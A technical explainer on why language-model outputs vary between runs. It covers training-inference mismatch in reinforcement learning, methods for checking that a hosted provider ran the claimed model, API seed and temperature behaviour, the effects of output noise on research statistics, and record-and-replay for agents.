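In an experiment by Horace He in Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 post, training without importance weighting was more stable when the sampler and the trainer produced identical bits. This suggests that rounding errors, though small and seemingly random, do not average out over a batch enough to be negligible next to the update itself.

A later paper, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, isolates the cause better. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine that uses the trainer's own model code and batch-invariant kernels, so its probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The paper compares VeXact with standard vLLM using REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch, so the update ratio doesn't affect the results. With vLLM, the training reward of Qwen3-30B-A3B began to fall after step 280, from 0.574 to 0.255, and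 its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score 0.534.

In another experiment, which trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, the VeXact run kept a reward of about 0.93, while one vLLM run fell to about 0.4 and another to nearly zero. The difference was in the same direction with two more random seeds and on a Llama model, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

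The errors didn't average out. In the GRPO runs, one common way of calculating the ratios distorted the training signal more for tokens from below-average answers than from above-average ones. In a separate test, the researchers checked whether each update made tokens from good answers more likely and tokens from bad answers less likely. During the first ten steps, 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

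Xin and colleagues got a similar result with DETENT in November 2026. They used a test from *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). (Qi and Liu's group, at Sea AI Lab, did not build BlockLock.) The test trains DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 math problems. The model initially solves each problem 20% to 80% of the time, so with a sound training method it should eventually solve nearly all of them.

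With the standard engine in BF16, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With DETENT, the KL divergence stayed at zero through step 600 and the reward reached 0.843. The DETENT run took 18% longer per token, mostly because of the trainer.

A deterministic serving mode alone doesn't make training on-policy, because the trainer has to add numbers in the same order as the server. In a 100-step test on Llama-3.1-8B, DETENT's trainer used the server's kernels and settings and matched the server's probability for every token exactly. When Xin and colleagues paired SGLang's deterministic mode with a trainer that used other batch-invariant kernels, between 9.9% and 63.9% of tokens matched at each step. This pairing took 1.47 times as long per token as standard training, while DETENT took at most 1.04 times as long.

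Large training jobs often split the model across different numbers of GPUs in the training and inference engines. Zhang and colleagues' fixed tree also removes the mismatch this causes. In a blog post, Zhang, Ding and colleagues report zero KL divergence between the engines and higher rewards than with batch-invariant kernels alone.

### Repeating a whole training run

Engineers can make a training run repeatable even if the two engines give different results. LMSYS and the developers of slime, a reinforcement-learning framework, did this in September 2025, when they trained Qwen3-8B twice and got identical curves.

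Besides making serving deterministic, the developers replaced FlashAttention-3 with FlashAttention-2, which has a deterministic backward pass. They also turned on the deterministic modes of Megatron and PyTorch and made the GPUs always use the same method to add their results. LMSYS still listed true on-policy training as a future goal.

Repeatability helps an engineer find out why a run failed. She can go back to the step before the failure, change one setting and see whether the run still fails. But repeatability doesn't prevent failures, since a run with mismatched engines would collapse the same way every time. Repeating a run exactly also adds no evidence that a training method works reliably, so researchers need runs with different seeds to test that.

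### Cheaper remedies for training

The textbook correction for off-policy data multiplies each answer's contribution to the update by its importance ratio. This removes the bias, but the ratios for long answers vary so widely that a few answers can dominate the update. Practical versions therefore cap each token's ratio or discard answers whose overall ratio is too high.

Qi and colleagues tried these corrections on the 1,460 problems. The table gives the highest training accuracy. Where two figures appear, they come from two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat.

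| Method | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, no correction | 73%, 84% | collapsed |
| BF16, token ratios capped | 82%, 88% | collapsed later |
| BF16, answers weighted as a whole, extreme ones discarded | 95% | stable but slow |
| FP16 in both engines | 99% | stable |

The corrections in the table need an extra forward pass, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds about 25% to training compute. They also leave a deployment gap, because the model is optimized using the trainer's calculations but users run it on an inference engine whose calculations can differ. On AIME 2024, the stable BF16 method scored 34% and FP16 scored 39%.

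Switching to FP16 takes a few lines of code and doesn't slow training. Its smaller rounding steps made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. With FP16, the corrected and uncorrected algorithms performed almost equally well. Qi and colleagues also got better results with FP16 on a 14-billion-parameter model and on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their runs with BF16 training and FP32 inference were also stable, but inference was nearly three times slower.

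FP16's weakness is its narrow range. Numbers above 65,504 overflow, and very small gradients (the numbers used to adjust each weight) round to zero. Trainers prevent this rounding by multiplying the gradients by a large factor and dividing it out later. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that overflow might cause trouble in extremely large models, but they expect engineers to solve it.

Corrections can work well in BF16 too if engineers combine them carefully. The VeXact researchers capped the token ratios and also discarded answers with a large total mismatch. On Qwen3-1.7B, this combination closely tracked the exact run. Filtering by the mismatch ratio worked better than filtering by a ratio that included the model's own updates. But the researchers could identify the best combination only because they had an exact run for comparison, and they describe choosing thresholds without one as largely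 ad hoc.

This evidence favors trying FP16 first if the model's numbers fit its range. If a team has to use BF16 or a smaller format, a correction that filters whole answers is the next thing to try. No choice is best in every case, and *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that each correction's outcome depends on the source of the mismatch.

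Exact agreement is most useful as a reference for tuning these methods, and for runs that remain unstable. It is unclear whether it trains better models than FP16, because Xin et al. and the VeXact paper compared it with standard BF16 runs. However, it adds 4% to 18% to the time per token, which may be less than a correction that needs an extra forward pass would add.

Engineers can also watch for training problems by logging the difference between the two engines' probabilities, which adds little overhead. In Qi and colleagues' tests, this difference grew before every collapse. A KL estimate based only on the trainer's probabilities can miss the problem. In one of the VeXact researchers' GRPO runs, such an estimate stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

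### Checking what a provider ran

A customer who pays for a particular model can't see whether the provider has compressed its weights to save money or added hidden instructions to the prompt. Honest providers also make mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. They also cite tests of the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions matched a reference version's use of tools only 61% to 72% of the time.

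The strictest check is to run the request again and compare every byte. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a service built on this idea:

1. The customer signs a request that fixes the model software, GPU type, driver, sampling settings and seed.
2. The provider runs it on a deterministic engine, then publishes an encrypted copy of the request and answer and a signed receipt.
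3. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the answer. A committee then reruns the request in protected hardware that keeps the text private.
4. If fewer than two-thirds of the committee get the same bytes, the provider loses money it has deposited.

If a provider gains G from a false answer and loses a deposit S when caught, cheating is unprofitable on average once the chance of a check exceeds G / (G + S). With a gain of $1 and a deposit of $99, checking just over 1% of requests is enough.

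In tests on two H100 machines, all 10,000 runs matched, and changing the batch size by up to 20% made no difference. No runs matched between an A100 and an H100, so the checkers need the same type of GPU as the provider. Alves and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.8%, but with batches of eight on an engine based on llama.cpp, so a busy server running vLLM may slow down more.

### Replaying the original batch

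A provider can also keep its ordinary kernels and record the conditions that affect rounding. Cankaya proposed this approach in June 2026, mainly for checking compliance with international agreements on AI. Most of these conditions, such as the type of GPU and the software versions, rarely change, so the main thing to record is the batch size, one number per forward pass. If prompt processing and decoding share a pass, the provider must also log which requests were at which stage and how long each request was. The checker then repeats the calculation under the same conditions, either on the same type of GPU or with the emulator described earlier.

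Recording these numbers doesn't slow the server, but the method fails with kernels that use atomic additions. Servers with prefix caching would probably need a fuller log, because Patodiya's tests showed that how an engine first computed the cached text can affect the answer.

A checker doesn't have to repeat everything. If a provider misreports a share p of its records and the checker tests k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

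1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this is 96%. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, would take about three server processors at ordinary speed and at least ten times as many with emulation.

But the 3,200 requests in this estimate come from only 50 batches. If a provider falsifies whole batches, the checker has only 50 independent samples, and the chance of catching it falls to about 5%. To keep the 96% chance, the checker would have to draw the requests from many more batches.

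Recorded replay can also detect extra requests that a provider secretly runs in a batch. With ordinary kernels, the extra requests may change the rounding, so the published results no longer fit the reported batch size. Batch-invariant kernels would give the same output with or without the extra requests, so a regulator who wants to find hidden work might prefer ordinary kernels.

### Statistical checks that tolerate rounding

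For many customers, it is enough to know that the provider generally uses the right model. Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR checks this from the text alone. The checker feeds the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it again, and adds the same random noise that the provider's seed should have produced. For each token, the score is

(z_v + T × g_v) − (z_c + T × g_c)

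Here z is a logit, g is the noise, T is the temperature, v is the token the checker would have chosen, and c is the token the provider claims to have chosen. The score is zero if the two tokens are the same. It is small if rounding reversed a near-tie, and tends to be larger if the provider used a different model. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

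Other methods check the model's internal values. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compresses them into a short fingerprint that the provider sends with the answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values less than small ones.

| Method | Burden on the provider | What it detected |
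|---|---|---|
| EigenAI | about 1.8% slower, one GPU type | any changed byte |
| Recorded replay | a log of batch conditions | any changed bit in the values checked |
| Token-DiFR | an agreed seed | 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, an 8-bit KV cache within about 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Activation-DiFR | a fingerprint of a few bytes per token | 4-bit weights within 2 tokens |
| TOPLOC | 8 bytes and 0.26 ms per token | a different model or an altered prompt, with no errors in its tests |

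The Token-DiFR figures are for near-perfect separation of honest and dishonest runs. When Karvonen and colleagues counted runs on several types of GPU as honest, the method could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, although it still caught 4-bit weights. TOPLOC, which takes 81 milliseconds per check, worked across the GPU types and attention kernels that Ong and colleagues tried, but they found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

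Fingerprints can't show how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write the answer with a small model, run the finished text through the large one and send a valid fingerprint. Token-DiFR can catch this because the seed almost completely determines the tokens. If the provider won't reveal seeds, a customer can still use Token-DiFR on greedy answers. Measuring the probability the trusted model assigns to the text also works without a seed, but it can need five to ten times as many tokens, and a provider can evade this check by adjusting the temperature.

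Statistical checks are the better choice for a customer who suspects that a provider has compressed a model, because compression affects every request. They are unsuitable for a dispute over one short answer, where a single changed token may matter and there are too few tokens to average, so such disputes are the strongest case for exact re-execution. Cryptographic proofs could settle one without a rerun, but Ong and colleagues calculate that one leading method would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

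### Finding faults and measuring quality

Exact replay makes software faults much easier to find. If an engineer reruns a failed request and changes only one component, any difference in the output must come from that component. Exact replay can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. While testing EigenAI, Alves and colleagues found that faulty memory made some results vary, and they turned on the hardware's error correction to fix the problem. They might have dismissed the variation as normal on an engine that doesn't guarantee repeatable output.

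If a failing request also fails when it runs alone with the cache off, an ordinary engine is usually repeatable enough for debugging. If it fails only under load, the engineer needs either a record of the batch it ran in or an engine whose answers don't depend on the batch.

Exact comparison is less useful as a routine test of new versions. A faster kernel may add numbers in a different order and change many answers without making them worse, so the test would fail after every such improvement. Comparing evaluation scores is a better way to check whether quality has changed.

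A score from a single run is still one sample, even if the engine can repeat it perfectly. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems. Its score in one run has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 9.1 percentage points

One seed might give 37% and another 60%. A deterministic engine will repeat the 37% every time, but this doesn't make 37% a better estimate of the model's ability. Averaging runs with different seeds, as Yuan and colleagues recommend, improves the estimate. With 16 runs, the standard deviation of the average falls to 2.3 points.

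More runs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few problems. If the 30 problems are a sample from a larger subject, a model might score higher or lower on 30 others. Even with the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, Xin and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of about 1.3 points on either side of each score.

To compare two models or engines, it helps to give both the same problems and count only those that one solves and the other doesn't. Suppose one system alone solves 12 problems and the other alone solves 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 14% of the time. The lead of seven problems is therefore weak evidence that the first system is better, and exact repetition wouldn't strengthen it.

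Testers who run a model with many recorded seeds on a deterministic engine can measure its average score and replay any failure. If they only need the average, they can get it for less money with ordinary serving.

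## What customers of hosted models can control

Most people reach a language model through a company's API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to the model over the internet. These customers write the prompt and can sometimes set the seed, but they cannot control the rest of the formula from the first section. Providers have also begun to remove some settings that customers used to have.

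### Temperature, seeds and model versions

Many current models no longer offer temperature 0. Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Both models ignore these settings, and later generations will return an error. To improve determinism, Google advises writing a system instruction (text that accompanies every prompt) with explicit rules. This can narrow the range of answers, but the random draws and the rounding can still vary.

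Other providers differ mainly in whether they tell customers that a model doesn't support the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models return an error if a request sets the temperature, while DeepSeek's R1 accepts the setting and ignores it. In a June 2026 test, R1 gave two different derivations when asked the same question twice at temperature 0. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, the Anthropic model no longer supports temperature, and OpenRouter drops the setting. A customer who sends temperature 0 through OpenRouter may wrongly believe that it took effect.

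OpenAI, Microsoft and Google don't guarantee that a fixed seed will produce identical answers. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs with a fixed seed as "(mostly) deterministic". OpenAI returns a system fingerprint, a code that changes when the company reconfigures its servers, which it says may happen a few times a year. Answers can differ even if the seed, settings and fingerprint match. OpenAI calls the chance of this small, while Microsoft, which sells the same models through Azure, calls some variation "not uncommon". Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* also promises only a best effort. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, users on OpenAI's forum report that the company has deprecated the seed in its Chat Completions interface and left it out of the newer Responses interface.

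OpenAI, Microsoft and Google therefore do not guarantee repeatable output. A hosted service can offer it, as EigenAI's design in the previous section shows, but its customers have to accept a fixed engine and GPU type.

Customers can often ask for a dated version of a model, such as Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. This keeps a new release from replacing the version they chose under the same name, but the provider can still change the inference engine, the hardware and the way it batches requests.

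### How much the answers vary

trendig's *LLM-Testing* reports an October 2026 test of a dated version of GPT-4.1 mini, an older model that still accepts both settings. The tester asked for three reasons why an unreliable software test might pass on a second try, and sent the request 100 times with each combination of settings:

| Seed | Different answers at temperature 0 | Different answers at temperature 1 |
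|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 100 |
| 42 every time | 30 | 26 |
| A new one each time | 27 | 100 |

At temperature 1, fixing the seed cut the number of different answers from 100 to 26, so the seed does control the random draws. That is about as many as at temperature 0, where there are no random draws. The remaining differences probably arose because the logits themselves varied.

Such variation can change test scores. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

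For current models, the most detailed measurement comes from October 2026. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, asked seven commercial models whether public documents about blood glucose meters met regulatory requirements. Each model had to give a label, such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", and quote its evidence. Suzuki reached each model through two services and sent 70 prompts five times a day on two days. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts got differing results on the first day, for six of the 14 combinations and for a model on Suzuki's own server:

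| Model and service | Label | Passages cited | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B, own server, batch-invariant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

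Over both days, at least one label changed in 12 of the 14 combinations. On one prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. Even when the label stayed the same, the model often cited different evidence, which matters to an expert who has to check it.

Much of this variation may be intentional sampling, because the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models rejected temperature 0 and ran at their default settings. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0 without reasoning and still changed four labels through Anthropic's own API. With reasoning turned down, more labels changed in seven of the eight combinations that allowed it. Five runs can easily miss a rare change, so a zero in the table doesn't prove that a service is stable. Suzuki's employer also sells a deterministic system for this kind of work.

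### What stays with the provider

Several causes of variation are outside the customer's control:

- **Load.** Other customers' requests change the shape of the batch.
- **Cache state.** Earlier traffic determines how much of a prompt the server recomputes. Suzuki found that differences between runs were associated with cache state on the Gemini API but not on the OpenAI services.
- **Hardware and engine.** Claude Haiku 4.5 was much steadier on Bedrock than on Anthropic's API, although the version and the settings were the same.
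- **Routing.** A service can send a request to a different data center, host company or model.
- **Silent updates.** A provider can change the model or its serving software without changing the name.

Customers will find it hard to tell a silent model update from ordinary noise. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that when researchers sent the same 100 ranking requests to a hosted model a day later, only 78 of the rankings matched. These mismatches don't by themselves show that the model was updated, because in a separate test, rankings from different days agreed almost as often (80.0% of cases) as rankings from the same day (80.5%).

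Suzuki saw the opposite pattern with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every label stayed the same within each day, but overnight one label changed through one Google service and two changed through the other. The chance that two full outputs differed was 1–9% within a day and 18–52% across days. This looks more like a change on Google's side, though Suzuki doesn't name a cause. To tell the two explanations apart, a customer has to repeat requests both within and across days.

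### When the output becomes research data

Economists and other social scientists now use language models to turn texts into numbers for statistical analysis. In *Randomness In Large Language Models* (July 2026), Coqueret, Llull and colleagues had models classify the sentiment of corporate filings and studied how variation in the classifications affected later regression results. They conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible through proprietary APIs, and that researchers should treat each output as a draw from a distribution rather than a fixed measurement. They also propose a standard for what articles and replication packages (the data and code published with an article) should report, with guidance for authors and journals' data editors.

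A regression estimates how much one quantity changes with another. If a researcher uses a noisy score as the explanatory variable, the noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. With a single explanatory variable and purely random noise,

estimated slope ≈ true slope × V_cases / (V_cases + V_noise)

V_cases is the variance of the score between texts, and V_noise is its variance between repeated runs on the same text. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make each of 6,075 forecasts three times, and about 96% of the variance was between cases. With that little noise, a slope based on single forecasts would be about 4% too small, and averaging three forecasts per case would reduce the error to 1.4%. If only 60% of the variance were between cases, the slope would be 40% too small with one run and 18% too small with three.

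That formula describes the average effect, but noise can push the estimate the other way in any one sample. Alex Kim shows that measures from a single run can produce unstable coefficients and spurious statistical significance. A researcher can check for this by repeating the whole analysis with each run's scores and reporting the range of results. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) similarly proposes counting a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, even if individual outputs differ.

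Averaging can't remove errors that a model makes every time. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score the same earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. The models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.52, and the choice of model could change the sign of a regression coefficient. Two versions of one company's model probably differ less, but the result shows why an undisclosed change of model matters more than noise that a researcher can average out.

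### Why a deterministic model does not make a deterministic agent

With greedy decoding or a fixed seed, step t of an agent's run is:

- y_t = F(x_t): the model turns the prompt into a request to a tool, such as a web search.
- o_t = G(y_t, E_t): the tool returns a result, which depends on the request and on the state of the outside world, E.
- x_{t+1} = x_t, then y_t, then o_t: the next prompt is the old one with the request and the result added.

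Deterministic inference makes a model give the same output for the same prompt, but an agent's prompts can differ between runs because they include output from its tools. Suppose an engineer twice asks an agent to repair a program, and both times it begins by running the program's tests. The first time the tool returns "1 test failed in 2.31 seconds", and the second time "1 test failed in 2.39 seconds". The model's second prompt now differs by one digit between the two runs. If two tokens are nearly tied for most likely to come next, that digit can change which file the agent opens first, and every later prompt will be different.

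Larger differences are common too. Web pages and the date can change between runs. The first run may leave files that the second finds. If an agent starts two searches at once and adds the results in the order they arrive, network delays can reorder the prompt. Search results can vary even when the documents stay the same. When Suzuki rebuilt a standard search index from the same data, the results changed for 3 of 33 queries. Software for reading scanned pages, run without batch invariance, produced different text for 13 of 42 documents.

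Agents can reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents tested whether anything in a data set predicted financial returns, with three runs on each of 20 data sets. When the data contained no real pattern, all three runs agreed on 80% of the data sets for the model Opus, 85% for Sol, 70% for Terra and 45% for Qwen3-32B. When the data contained a weak real pattern, the Qwen3-32B runs agreed on only 15%.

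Some processes don't need identical runs. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes variation in the model's output from variation in the process around it. If a payment system accepts only "approve" or "reject" from a model, the wording of the model's explanation doesn't affect the payment as long as the decision stays the same.

### Record and replay

An engineer can remove the outside world from a repeated run by recording it:

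1. During the first run, the software saves every tool request and its result, including readings of the clock.
2. During the replay, it looks up each request and returns the saved result instead of calling the tool.
3. If the agent makes a request that isn't in the record, the software stops and reports where the runs diverged.

The record has to include the order of the requests, because reading a file before and after an edit gives different results. Results of parallel requests should enter the prompt in a fixed order. If the model is deterministic, the replay then matches the original at every step. Because the replay uses recorded results, it also doesn't send an email or make a payment a second time.

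Customers of a hosted model can also record its responses. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) provides every response from its experiment in a public 20-megabyte database, indexed by the full request. Anyone can recompute all the paper's figures from the database for free, while running the experiment again would cost about $139. But replaying recorded responses tests only the surrounding software and analysis. If an engineer changes the prompt, the database has no matching response, and the model has to run again.

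### Practical steps

Storing outputs is the cheapest precaution, and the only one that still works after a provider retires a model. Suzuki notes that manufacturers must keep technical records on medical devices for at least ten years, but providers retire models with a few months' notice. The stored record should include the full request, the raw response, the date, the exact model name, the service used, any fingerprint, and the settings the service actually accepted. Published research has often omitted some of this. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) describes attempts to rerun published software-engineering studies, one of which didn't specify its model version.

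Customers who need the same answer again have to run an open-weight model on a fixed set of software and hardware. Suzuki did this with Gemma 4 31B on one GPU, using vLLM 0.29.0. With batch-invariant mode off and eight senders submitting requests at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on five. With the mode on, each prompt gave the same output every time, across 350 outputs, and the job took 18% longer. The results still depended on the hardware and engine settings. Moving the complete system to an H100 changed 34 of 776 labels, and lowering the number of prompt tokens that the engine could process at once changed about 15% of the outputs when eight requests ran together. Customers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company don't have this control, because the host chooses the engine and its settings.

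Customers who only need a reliable average can stay with a hosted model and repeat their requests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of a score based on N problems with R runs each:

Var = (V_between + V_within / R) / N

V_between measures how much the chance of success varies from problem to problem, and V_within measures the variation between runs on the same problem. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 problems and a 10% chance of solving each of another 50. V_between is 0.16 and V_within is 0.09. Running each problem once gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, running each five times gives 4.2, and no number of runs can bring it below 4.0. For the same price as the five runs, running 500 similar problems once each would reduce it to 2.2.
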